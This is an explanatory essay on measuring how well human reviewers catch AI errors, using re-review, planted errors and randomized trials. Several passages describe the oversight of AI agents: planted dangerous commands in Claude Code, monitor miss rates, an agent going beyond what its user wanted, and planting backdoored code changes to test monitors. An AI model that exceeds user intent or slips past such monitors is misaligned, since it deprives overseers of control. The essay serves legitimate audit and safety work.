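Let r be the error rate among approved cases. As before, o is the override rate and e is the AI error rate. Approvals make up 1 − o of all outputs, so r(1 − o) is the share of all outputs that were wrong and got approved. Dividing by e gives the share of the AI's errors that reviewers missed, and the rest is the catch rate:

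c = 1 − r(1 − o) / e

The earlier comparison of override rates included an office with an accurate AI and careful reviewers. In that office, the AI is wrong on 3% of claims, reviewers override 2.99%, and a large enough re-review would find errors in about 0.31% of approvals. Under the formula, the catch rate is 90%. In the office with a poor AI and inattentive reviewers, 13.3% of approvals are wrong, and the catch rate is 14%.

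To use this formula, the auditor needs a value for e. A sample of approvals cannot provide one because reviewers have already removed some of the errors. Someone has to judge a random sample of the AI's outputs as they were before review. The accuracy test in the ICO's toolkit could supply e if it covers the same kinds of claims.

Without e, the auditor can easily credit a reviewer with the AI's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the errors made by an AI that is wrong on 3% of claims, leaving about 0.3% of claims wrong. A colleague approves everything unread, but works with an AI that is wrong on only 0.3% of claims. If the auditor rereads 1,000 approvals from each, both samples will contain about three errors. Even rereading every approval would not show that the reviewer catches 90% of errors and the colleague catches none.

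In this example the colleague's override rate of zero is a clue, but someone who overrode 3% of claims at random would have nearly the same rate as the diligent reviewer. Rereading the overrides would distinguish the two, because nearly all of the random ones would replace a correct output with a wrong one.

While the AI is accurate, claimants may not care whether it or the reviewers deserve the credit for correct decisions. But if the whole office approves everything unread and a software update raises the AI's error rate from 0.3% to 3%, wrong decisions would rise from 120 a month to 1,200. Careful reviewers would have stopped most of that increase.

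Medical laboratories have faced the same confusion with cervical smears, which screeners examine under a microscope for abnormal cells. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* gives an example in which screeners find 20 abnormal smears among 1,000, and rescreening the other 980 reveals five more. Only 0.5% of the negative reports were wrong, but the screeners missed five of the 25 abnormal smears, or 20%. CDC considers a miss rate above 20% a possible sign of a problem. According to its appendix, some published studies mistakenly reported the share of negative smears found to be wrong as the miss rate.

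In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a US advisory committee, the cytologist Gill (2012) calls some correct results "false true negatives". The screener is right because the smear happened to be normal, and would have been right without looking at it. In 1993, after inspectors found substantial deficiencies at a Rhode Island hospital laboratory, the hospital had almost 30,000 smears reread. According to CDC, the laboratory had read 99.4% of them correctly, but that figure is weak evidence of how many abnormal smears it had missed.

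### How many cases an estimate needs

A month's work for one claims reviewer is 1,000 cases, and a second judge who reads as carefully will need at least as long. Suppose the AI error rate is 3%, the true catch rate is 90%, and each sample contains about the number of errors the auditor would expect. The auditor could use any of three designs:

| What the second judge reads | Cases | Range for the catch rate (at least 90% confidence) |
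|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs before review and 1,000 separate approvals | 2,000 | 58% to 99% |
| 1,000 approvals and 200 overrides | 1,200 | 75% to 98% |
| 1,000 outputs before review, which then go through normal review | 1,000 | 76% to 97% |

The range for separate samples is wide because 1,000 approvals contain only about three errors, and finding three is compatible with a true r anywhere from 0.06% to 0.87%. To find about 30 errors, the judge would have to read about 9,700 approvals, nearly a month's work for ten people. Even then, the range for the catch rate would be 79% to 95%.

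Rereading overrides takes less work because errors are common among them. If 180 of 200 overrides were right, the auditor can estimate that the office's 1,196 overrides caught about 1,080 errors, and add the estimated number of missed errors to get the total. CDC uses essentially the same method for smears. It works only if the log records every correction. That would not have been true at the Polish job centres where clerks could change the answers that went into the score.

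Following the same 1,000 outputs through review takes even less work. The judge finds 30 errors but doesn't tell the reviewers, and the auditor counts how many the reviewers then catch. If they catch 27, the office has to correct the other three before any letters go out.

All these designs work less well as the AI makes fewer errors. If the AI error rate is 0.3%, 1,000 outputs contain about three errors. Even if reviewers caught all three, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the catch rate was above 37%.

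Bad review is much easier to detect when the system makes many errors. In the office with the 15% error rate, a sample of 300 outputs would contain about 45 errors, and a sample of 300 approvals would contain about 40. Those counts would rule out a catch rate much above one half.

### When the second reader misses errors too

US rules require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cervical smears that their screeners report as negative. New York State's standard (Wadsworth Center, 2016) applies the 10% to each screener separately, so a large laboratory cannot leave any screener out.

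But 10% of one person's work contains few errors. Suppose two screeners each read 5,000 smears, of which 2.5% are abnormal, and one misses a fifth of the abnormal smears while the other misses two-fifths. A 10% recheck would include on average 2.5 of the first screener's misses and five of the second's. A laboratory that investigated anyone with four or more misses in the recheck would clear the worse screener about 27% of the time and investigate the better one about 24% of the time. *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* describes a laboratory that rechecked 3,097 of its 31,914 smears over nine months and found seven errors in the original reports and two by the rescreeners.

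These calculations assume that rescreeners find every error, but the evidence suggests that they miss most of them. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) analysed a trial with 25,124 slides. Manual rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal smears, more than three times the miss rate of the original screening. The paper concluded that routine rescreening cannot be used to calculate how many abnormal smears the original screeners miss. If rescreeners missed errors at this rate, rechecking the worse screener's 5,000 smears would find no errors about a quarter of the time.

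Careless rescreening also makes the original work look better, as Gill points out. Suppose screeners find 80 of 100 abnormal smears, and rescreeners find five of the remaining 20. The laboratory will report a miss rate of 5 out of 85, or 6%, when the true rate is 20%. Gill mentions a laboratory that rechecked 200,000 tests in three months and reported no errors for 33 of its 65 screeners. That is about 3,000 tests per screener, which would contain about 15 misses at the rate in CDC's example. Some of those screeners may have been excellent, but Gill suspects the rescreening, and I would too if the smears were at all typical.

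A better method is to have the second person judge each case before the first one does. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) describes how a Montreal laboratory did this with 51,792 smears. One screener took a quick look at each smear, usually for 45 to 90 seconds, and recorded a judgement without marking the slide. A different screener then examined the smear fully without knowing that judgement, and a pathologist settled any disagreement. Because the quick look came first, the laboratory could also measure how much it missed and correct for that.

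The laboratory's screeners caught 85% to 88% of abnormal smears, while most US laboratories that relied on rescreening reported rates well above 95%. Individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that spread is probably due to chance, because the screener who read the fewest smears (281) would have seen only about nine abnormal ones.

The claims office could copy this by having a second judge decide some claims before the normal review. The result may still overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch, because the judge is likely to find the easier errors, which reviewers are also more likely to catch.

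For correcting errors, a quick look at every case can be better than a thorough look at a few. According to *Technological advances*, a history of cervical screening in Wales, experts recommended rechecking every negative smear for 60 seconds over fully rescreening 10%. For claims, the quick check might be comparing the start date with the policy in every refusal, which takes about 20 seconds per case.

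### Colleagues grading colleagues

In the American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme, a radiologist who compares a new scan with an older one during their normal work also grades a colleague's report on the older scan. This adds little work, but the grader can read the colleague's conclusion before forming their own.

Graders report fewer serious discrepancies than critics expect. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* notes that some people attribute this to radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues. It contrasts the low rate with blinded studies in which readers disagreed, sometimes on 30% of cases or more. Reluctance is a plausible cause, but part of the gap arises because research studies include more abnormal scans. If radiologists miss 30% of abnormalities and 10% to 15% of scans are abnormal, they make errors on 3% to 4.5% of all scans. *Error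 and discrepancy in radiology* cites nearly the same error rates, 3% to 5% in daily work and about 30% in retrospective studies.

Senior doctors who check trainees' reports find more to correct. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, consultants disagreed with 14% of 1,250 provisional reports on CT scans, and graded 3% as clinically significant errors that the trainee should have avoided. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* found discrepancies in 14.5% of 993 scans, including 5.6% that could change the patient's treatment. Trainees probably make more mistakes than the radiologists in RADPEER, so these figures do not show how much RADPEER misses. But consultants have less reason to be tactful with trainees, and they have to sign the final report themselves. If the 40 claims reviewers reread each other's work, the auditor should at least hide their names.

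### Whether doctors were right to override alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these warnings. Where pharmacists or doctors later judged the overrides, they considered between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. A high override rate can therefore come from careless doctors or from a system that produces useless warnings.

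*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, has one of the more careful designs. The researchers sampled 300 overridden warnings, 200 of them from the doctors who overrode most often. A researcher and a physician judged each case against written criteria, and a third person helped resolve disagreements. The judges did not know any individual doctor's override rate. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93.

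Agreement that high shows that the judges applied the criteria consistently, but other researchers may choose different criteria. Poly and colleagues list two studies of intensive care units from overlapping periods in 2016. One classed none of the drug-interaction alert overrides as appropriate, and the other classed 82% as appropriate. Differences in the alerts may explain much of the gap, but an auditor should still be wary of comparing such percentages between offices.

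Most of these studies also leave out the alerts that doctors accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* included 200 alerts that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not. Only 28 of the 382, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The researchers deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the figure does not apply to all alerts. But a doctor who dismissed every alert in this sample without reading it would have been right about 93% of the time.

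### Corrections that arrive later

Appeals, complaints and reversed decisions also involve a second review, but only of cases that someone had a reason to reopen. *Evaluation of the 5-Year Review of Negative Cervical Smears* (Tabbara and Sidawy, 1996) studied a US rule that requires laboratories to re-examine a woman's negative smears from the previous five years when she is diagnosed with cervical cancer or a high-grade lesion.

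Samples chosen from cases where errors are more likely have higher error rates than random samples. At one state laboratory listed in CDC's appendix, rereaders found errors in 0.7% of a random sample of negative smears, 1.5% of smears from high-risk patients, and 13.6% of smears from the five years before a serious diagnosis. Rereading the last group is useful for learning what screeners overlook, but its error rate would be about 19 times too high as an estimate for all negative smears.

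There can also be far fewer successful appeals than errors. Suppose the claims office wrongly refuses 60 claims in a month and overpays another 60. If 20 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and win, and nobody reports an overpayment, the office learns of only 20 of its 120 errors. If successful appeals then fall to 10, reviewers may have improved, or the office may have made its appeal form harder to find.

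Software teams get a similar signal when developers revert a change, or undo it after it has gone into the product. At the company studied by He and colleagues, output per developer rose to 2.09 times its early-2025 level by April 2026. Over the study, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes reverted did not rise, though one might expect it to if those reviewers had been catching many serious faults.

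This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a smaller decline could go unnoticed. Suppose 2% of changes used to be faulty and developers reverted half of those. If 3% are now faulty and developers revert a third of those, they revert 1% of all changes in both cases. Developers might revert a smaller fraction of faulty changes because they read less of the code and notice fewer faults, or because they ask an AI tool to write a fix instead of undoing the change.

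In the researchers' model, the number of bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for output as a whole. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. Fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The researchers caution that counting reverts and follow-up fixes misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

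A blind re-review could narrow this down. Engineers could look for faults in random samples of changes from before and after the company adopted AI, without knowing which period each change came from or whether a person had reviewed it. To learn what the human reviewers contributed, the engineers would also have to judge the changes as they were before review.

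## Planting known errors to measure what reviewers catch

A re-review can measure a catch rate only if the second judge finds enough of the AI's errors, and an accurate AI makes few. An auditor can get round this by planting wrong outputs in the reviewers' ordinary queue, making sure that none can take effect, and counting how many the reviewers reject or correct. This is the most direct way to test whether a reviewer would catch an error.

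### Building the test claims

In the claims office, the auditor could start with closed claims from earlier years, using only those where two experts have agreed on the correct outcome. To imitate the roof claim, the auditor would leave the start date in the policy at 1 March, write 10 March in the AI's summary, and change the recommendation from "pay" to "refuse". The software would then send the claim to a random reviewer at a random time.

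The payment and letter systems need a hidden list of test claims so that they don't send payments or letters for them. The auditor should approve a few test claims before any reviewer sees one, to check that nothing is sent. Using live claims would be more realistic, but a real customer would have to wait while the office undid the test. After the test, the office should remove the test claims from its override statistics and from any data used to retrain the AI.

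A reviewer who overrides the refusal because the builder's estimate looks odd has not caught the wrong date. The auditor should therefore read reviewers' reasons and count only overrides that correct the planted error. Someone who overrides everything would also catch every planted error, so Ghanem recommends adding matched cases with no flaw. In the claims office, these would show how often reviewers override correct outputs.

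### What 30 catches prove

If reviewers catch all of n planted errors, the 95% lower confidence bound on their catch rate is 0.05^(1/n). This is the formula for a clean sample of records, applied to misses instead of deviations. Catching 30 of 30 gives a lower bound of 90.5%, and catching 60 of 60 gives 95.1%.

A few misses lower the bound quickly. A reviewer who catches 27 of 30 planted errors has an observed rate of 90%, but the auditor can claim only that the true rate is at least 76%. If the reviewer catches 54 of 60, the observed rate is still 90%, but the bound is 81%.

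Giving each of the 40 reviewers 30 planted errors would take 1,200 test claims and, at nine and a half minutes each, 190 hours of reviewing time. If the auditor only wants the office's average, 60 test claims assigned at random are enough for the bounds above. Each reviewer would then get only one or two, too few to judge anyone individually.

The auditor can also use the misses, which are reviews known to be perfunctory, to estimate how often a check of the log flags such reviews.

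### Developers and the dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a planted-error test of people who supervise an AI agent. Claude Code is the company's agent for writing software, and in manual mode it asks the user for permission before running commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

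The gap suggests that people review plans more carefully, but it doesn't prove that they approve commands without checking them. Most commands are probably safe, and a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. As with any override rate, interpreting the gap requires knowing how many of the approved commands were dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved the command.

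The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance cannot explain the low rate. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause of the drop, but Anthropic does not report randomizing when the command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

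Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that can replace the permission prompts. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, with a confidence interval of about 87% to 91%. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked. They stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review after the automated check would have raised the total from 937 to 943. That is a catch rate of 5% on the commands the check missed, compared with 15% on those it blocked. However, people who knew that a prompt had already passed a check might behave differently.

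The 13.6% catch rate may not apply elsewhere. The testers had no code or customers at stake, which probably made them less careful than at work, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Each saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether about one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester is careful about one time in seven. Choosing reviewers better could help in the first case, but the second would require changing the task. Claims reviewers have about nine and a half minutes for each decision, so their catch rate could be much higher.

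Anthropic also had a product to support, since it published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material that the agent reads.

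The comparison is with users' ordinary approval clicks, not with careful review. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which put the approval rate at 93%, warned that the automated check is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August article still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

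### Why the real sessions are weaker evidence

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session caused and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is observational. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The sample also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

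The same percentages could also arise if the two modes were equally dangerous, because they are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 63 involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. The planted test avoids this problem because the testers and the automated check faced the same commands.

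Permission records can also leave out much of what the agent does, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

### Projected guns at airports

Airports have planted errors in daily work for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the introduction of the method, called threat image projection, at US checkpoints. The X-ray machine randomly displays fictional images of items such as guns and records how screeners respond. Officials hoped that this would make screeners more diligent as well as measure their performance. Schwaninger and Wales cite Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors as evidence that the principle is older than airport screening.

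When an airport screener presses the button to report a threat, the system shows whether the threat was a projected image. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the image, so that the test does not hide a real weapon.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added these images to the X-rays of 2.9% of bags. At the same rate, a reviewer who handles 1,000 claims a month would get 29 test claims.

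To find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, the researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them instead of chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups. Experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 images, depending on the period. If claims reviewers vary as much as these screeners did, an office that plants 30 errors per reviewer each month would need one to two years of data to reach 0.9.

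Screeners' scores on projected images also predicted how well they detected real objects. The airport ran covert tests in which people tried to smuggle in items such as knives and bombs. The odds that a screener passed a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their score.

But the scores overestimated real detection. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items in the 1,184 covert tests the researchers analysed, and a larger share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on projected images to find 90% of real threats. They recommend keeping both kinds of test, partly because a screener who learns that the system did not project an image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

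### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Real bombs almost never appear at a checkpoint, and their rarity alone makes them harder to catch. In a typical laboratory experiment, people look for a letter T among many Ls, and the researchers vary how often a T appears. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that miss rates can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets become rare and nothing else changes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

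Later work supports this finding. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people become much more willing to answer "nothing there" when targets are rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items does not consistently change. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers. The average effect may be overstated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

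Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and blame drifting attention for most of the misses (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). Reading a claim differs from searching a picture, but a reviewer who has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row may well expect the next to be correct too.

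Planting errors makes errors more common than they are in normal review. Suppose the AI is wrong on 0.3% of claims, so a reviewer who checks 1,000 claims a month will see about three errors. Adding 30 planted errors makes errors almost 11 times as frequent. A reviewer who notices the increase may check more carefully, and the test will then overstate the share of errors that reviewer catches in a normal month.

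Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues observed such an improvement in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). They mixed 50 extra trials with known targets into 250 ordinary ones, which raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. People then found more of the targets in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment, the share they found rose from 68% to 76%. They seem to have improved because targets appeared more common, not because they received feedback on the extra trials.

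This effect benefits an office that plants errors permanently, because the extra care is real and the measured catch rate describes how the office actually works. But an auditor who tests for a single month can't assume the result holds for the whole year, because reviewers may have been less careful in the other months. The auditor could instead plant five errors per reviewer each month. This raises the frequency of errors only from 0.3% to 0.8% and still gives 60 results per reviewer over a year, but a bad reviewer could work for many months before the auditor had enough data to notice.

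In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after every trial whether they were right strengthened their bias towards answering "nothing there", probably because most of the messages confirmed that there was no target. A claims office could therefore tell reviewers which planted errors they missed without confirming every correct approval.

### When planted errors look planted

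A test measures the wrong skill if reviewers can tell it is a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate a sample drawn from 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible artifacts or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for the artifacts instead of weapons.

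Suppose that claims reviewers recognise 34% of planted errors as tests and catch all of those, but catch only 60% of the rest. The measured catch rate will be 74%, which is higher than the 60% rate for errors that look real.

Familiarity can have the same effect. The average score at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from screeners remembering the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. The US Transportation Security Administration addresses this problem by keeping tens of thousands of images and regularly adding new threats, according to TSA's *Covert Testing*.

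Buser and colleagues also recommend checking images for artifacts and replacing the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes cannot distinguish good screeners from very good ones. This makes sense for ranking people, but an auditor who wants to know what share of the AI's real errors reviewers catch should keep the easy errors, because the AI makes those too.

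Errors that people invent are often too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors inserted into scientific papers. The first errors were so basic that AI models caught them immediately. Creating less obvious ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. In the claims office, the equivalent would be an AI summary that states every fact correctly but omits the exclusion that decides the claim.

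A claims office can reduce these problems by reusing mistakes its AI has made. It can also mix planted errors with ordinary claims and ask an experienced reviewer from outside the test to pick out the planted ones. If that person does no better than chance, the planted errors are probably hard to recognise.

### Errors of a kind nobody planted

A catch rate applies only to the kinds of error in the test. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 30 planted errors in start dates and 15 of 30 missed exclusions. The combined rate is 75%. If the AI's real errors are 20% wrong dates and 80% missed exclusions, the rate that matters to customers is

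0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

Ghanem recommends reporting each class of fault separately, with confidence intervals. The auditor can then weight the classes by how often a re-review finds them among the AI's own errors. The total will still omit any kind of error that neither the AI's developers nor the auditor has thought of.

Planting errors can widen the gap in how well reviewers catch different kinds of error. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, participants searched for both a T and an O. Some were given extra known targets of only one kind, and they got better at finding that kind but no better at finding the other. The remedy is to vary the kinds of error planted, because claims reviewers who meet a wrong date every day may become excellent at checking dates but still miss exclusions.

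A reviewer's miss rate on one test set does not establish its miss rate on another. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Code's automated check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The real sample was small and contained a different kind of action, but quoting 5.7% as the check's general miss rate would still have been badly misleading.

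### Fairness to the reviewers

Secret tests can make staff feel that their employer is trying to trap them, especially if a few misses can cost them a bonus. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold on projected images, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores.

Disciplining reviewers for missing planted errors is unfair when the test is small. Suppose all 40 claims reviewers have a true catch rate of 90%, each gets 30 planted errors, and the office disciplines anyone who catches 24 or fewer. Each reviewer has about a 7% chance of scoring that low through bad luck, so the office would on average discipline about three people who are as good as their colleagues.

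At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, screeners knew that the system monitored their detection, and staff discussed the result of each covert test with the screeners involved. The claims office could likewise announce that it plants errors, without saying when or which, and explain each miss afterwards. It could use early results only to decide what training the whole group needs, and wait for far more data before judging individuals. Announcing the programme will probably make reviewers somewhat more careful, which is a benefit if the programme is permanent.

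### Who is asking for these tests

The ICO's audit toolkit lists mystery shopping under "options to consider", not under ways to meet its expectations, and sets no target catch rate. As described, reviewers get the misleading information if they disagree with the AI. Taken literally, this tests whether reviewers who have spotted a problem stand by their judgement, not whether they spot it. In the roof claim, a message might appear after the override giving 10 March as the confirmed start date. A good reviewer would go back to the policy and keep the override.

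Ghanem's July 2026 proposal goes further and recommends that organisations track the catch rate on planted faults over time. It also recommends periodically testing whether reviewers can find faults without the AI's help, since someone who cannot do the task alone is unlikely to correct an AI that does it badly. Ghanem advises organisations to keep the test set secret and rotate it, because anyone who learns it can prepare for it. The proposal is conceptual and reports no new data.

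In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed similar figures for companies that use AI agents to develop new AI. These companies would report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. For decisions reserved for people, such as whether to deploy a model, they would plant flawed proposals and report how many the responsible staff override. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the staff who review what the monitors flag. The Claude Code study tested people as users, not as reviewers of flagged work.

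They cite airport screening and US clinical laboratories as precedents. The laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows, or face sanctions. They caution that such tests probably overstate real detection rates, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

Pistillo and colleagues would plant flaws across all of the agents' activity, not just in what reaches reviewers. If monitors flag 90% of planted flaws and reviewers catch 80% of those, the company catches 72% overall, but a test of only the reviewers' queue would show 80%. The difference can be far larger. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after automated filtering.

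The claims office can follow the same principle by planting errors in some of the AI's outputs before software decides which ones a reviewer will see. If the system then tries to settle one of these test claims overnight with no reviewer, the auditor has found a gap that errors planted in the reviewers' queue would never reveal.

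## Experiments on whether review changes outcomes

A reviewer who catches most planted errors can still make decisions worse by overriding correct outputs. To find out whether review helps overall, an auditor has to compare decisions made by the AI and reviewer together against those the AI would have made alone on the same kinds of case.

The AI alone gets a share e of its outputs wrong. After review, the wrong decisions are the errors that reviewers missed plus the correct outputs that they wrongly overrode:

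e·(1 − c) + (1 − e)·g

Review therefore helps only if e·c is larger than (1 − e)·g. The table applies this to the two claims offices from the discussion of override rates and to a third with a very accurate AI:

| AI error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Correct outputs wrongly overridden (g) | Wrong decisions a month, AI alone | Wrong decisions a month, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 0.3% | 1,200 | 236 |
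| 15% | 14% | 1% | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| 0.3% | 90% | 1% | 120 | 411 |

In the third office, reviewers catch 90% of the AI's errors and still more than triple the number of wrong decisions.

A blind re-review of claims can show whether the AI's recommendation and the final decision were right, which a log does not show. The office could also remove the reviewers from a random half of its claims, but the claimants in that half would get solely automated decisions.

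In many other jobs, even an expert can't determine the missing outcome. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. A randomised experiment can solve part of this problem.

### Judges with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise or to demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and local rules turn the scores into a recommendation. In September 2025, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues published *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, an analysis of 1,891 first arrests in which chance determined whether the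 judge saw the recommendation. The data are interim and cover about 40% of the cases enrolled.

According to counts in an earlier and longer version by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they had seen it and 69.9% when they had not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An auditor who had records only from cases where judges saw the recommendation could not measure this difference and might conclude that judges mostly follow the score.

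The random split also helps with selective labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 people. Judges without the score release 700, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 100 commit a new crime. Judges with the score release 750, of whom 640 stay out of trouble and 110 commit a new crime. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Judges with the score released 40 more of them, so they must have demanded bail unnecessarily from 40 fewer. They also released ten more people who committed a new crime, so their total errors fell by 30, although nobody knows how many people on bail would have behaved well.

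In the real data, the score did not significantly change the judges' error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear sign that judges who saw the recommendation overrode it in the right cases.

No group in the trial had bail decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only put limits on how well that would have worked. They could see what people did when judges released them despite a recommendation of bail, but when judges demanded bail despite a recommendation of release, they couldn't see what those people would have done if released. The limits were still narrow enough to show that using the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judges' decisions did.

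Whether the judges made better decisions overall depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. For new crimes of any kind, the evidence clearly favours the judges over the score only if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. For violent crimes, that threshold was 0.35 in the 2024 version.

A court could truthfully report that judges who saw the risk score required less unnecessary bail than decisions based on the score alone would have. But judges did about as well without the score, so the result is evidence for keeping the judges but not for buying the score.

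*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. When the judge and the score disagreed, the judge was usually harsher, the reverse of the pattern in Wisconsin. Utah judges demanded cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of cases without the score and 46.1% with it. Total disagreement, in either direction, fell from about 58% to 52%, a shift close to Wisconsin's. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, likewise concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

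### Physicians and a failing AI

Unlike the future behaviour that judges have to forecast, a heart sound already has a correct classification when a physician hears it, so researchers can score the AI, the physician and the two together exactly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, npj Digital Medicine, 13 November 2026).

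The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then set its answers by hand. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with an on-screen picture of a different recording, as a further hint that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the AI alone would have given 432 correct answers out of 480, and review lowered that number to 391. Participants must have rejected at least 41 of the AI's correct answers, or 9%, and they rejected 89 if they also caught all 48 of its errors. In the last block, the AI alone would have given no correct answers, and review raised the number to 280.

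Because every AI answer in the last block was wrong, the 58% is also the share of errors caught. That is far above the 14% of dangerous commands that testers blocked in the Claude Code study, but random guessing between the two possible answers would have caught 50%.

Half the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer, which let the researchers measure unassisted accuracy. Unassisted accuracy stayed roughly level throughout and was higher than accuracy with the AI from the second block on, so these physicians would have done better without the AI when it was failing.

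The researchers had expected judging first to protect people from bad advice. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, part of that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that judging first helped.

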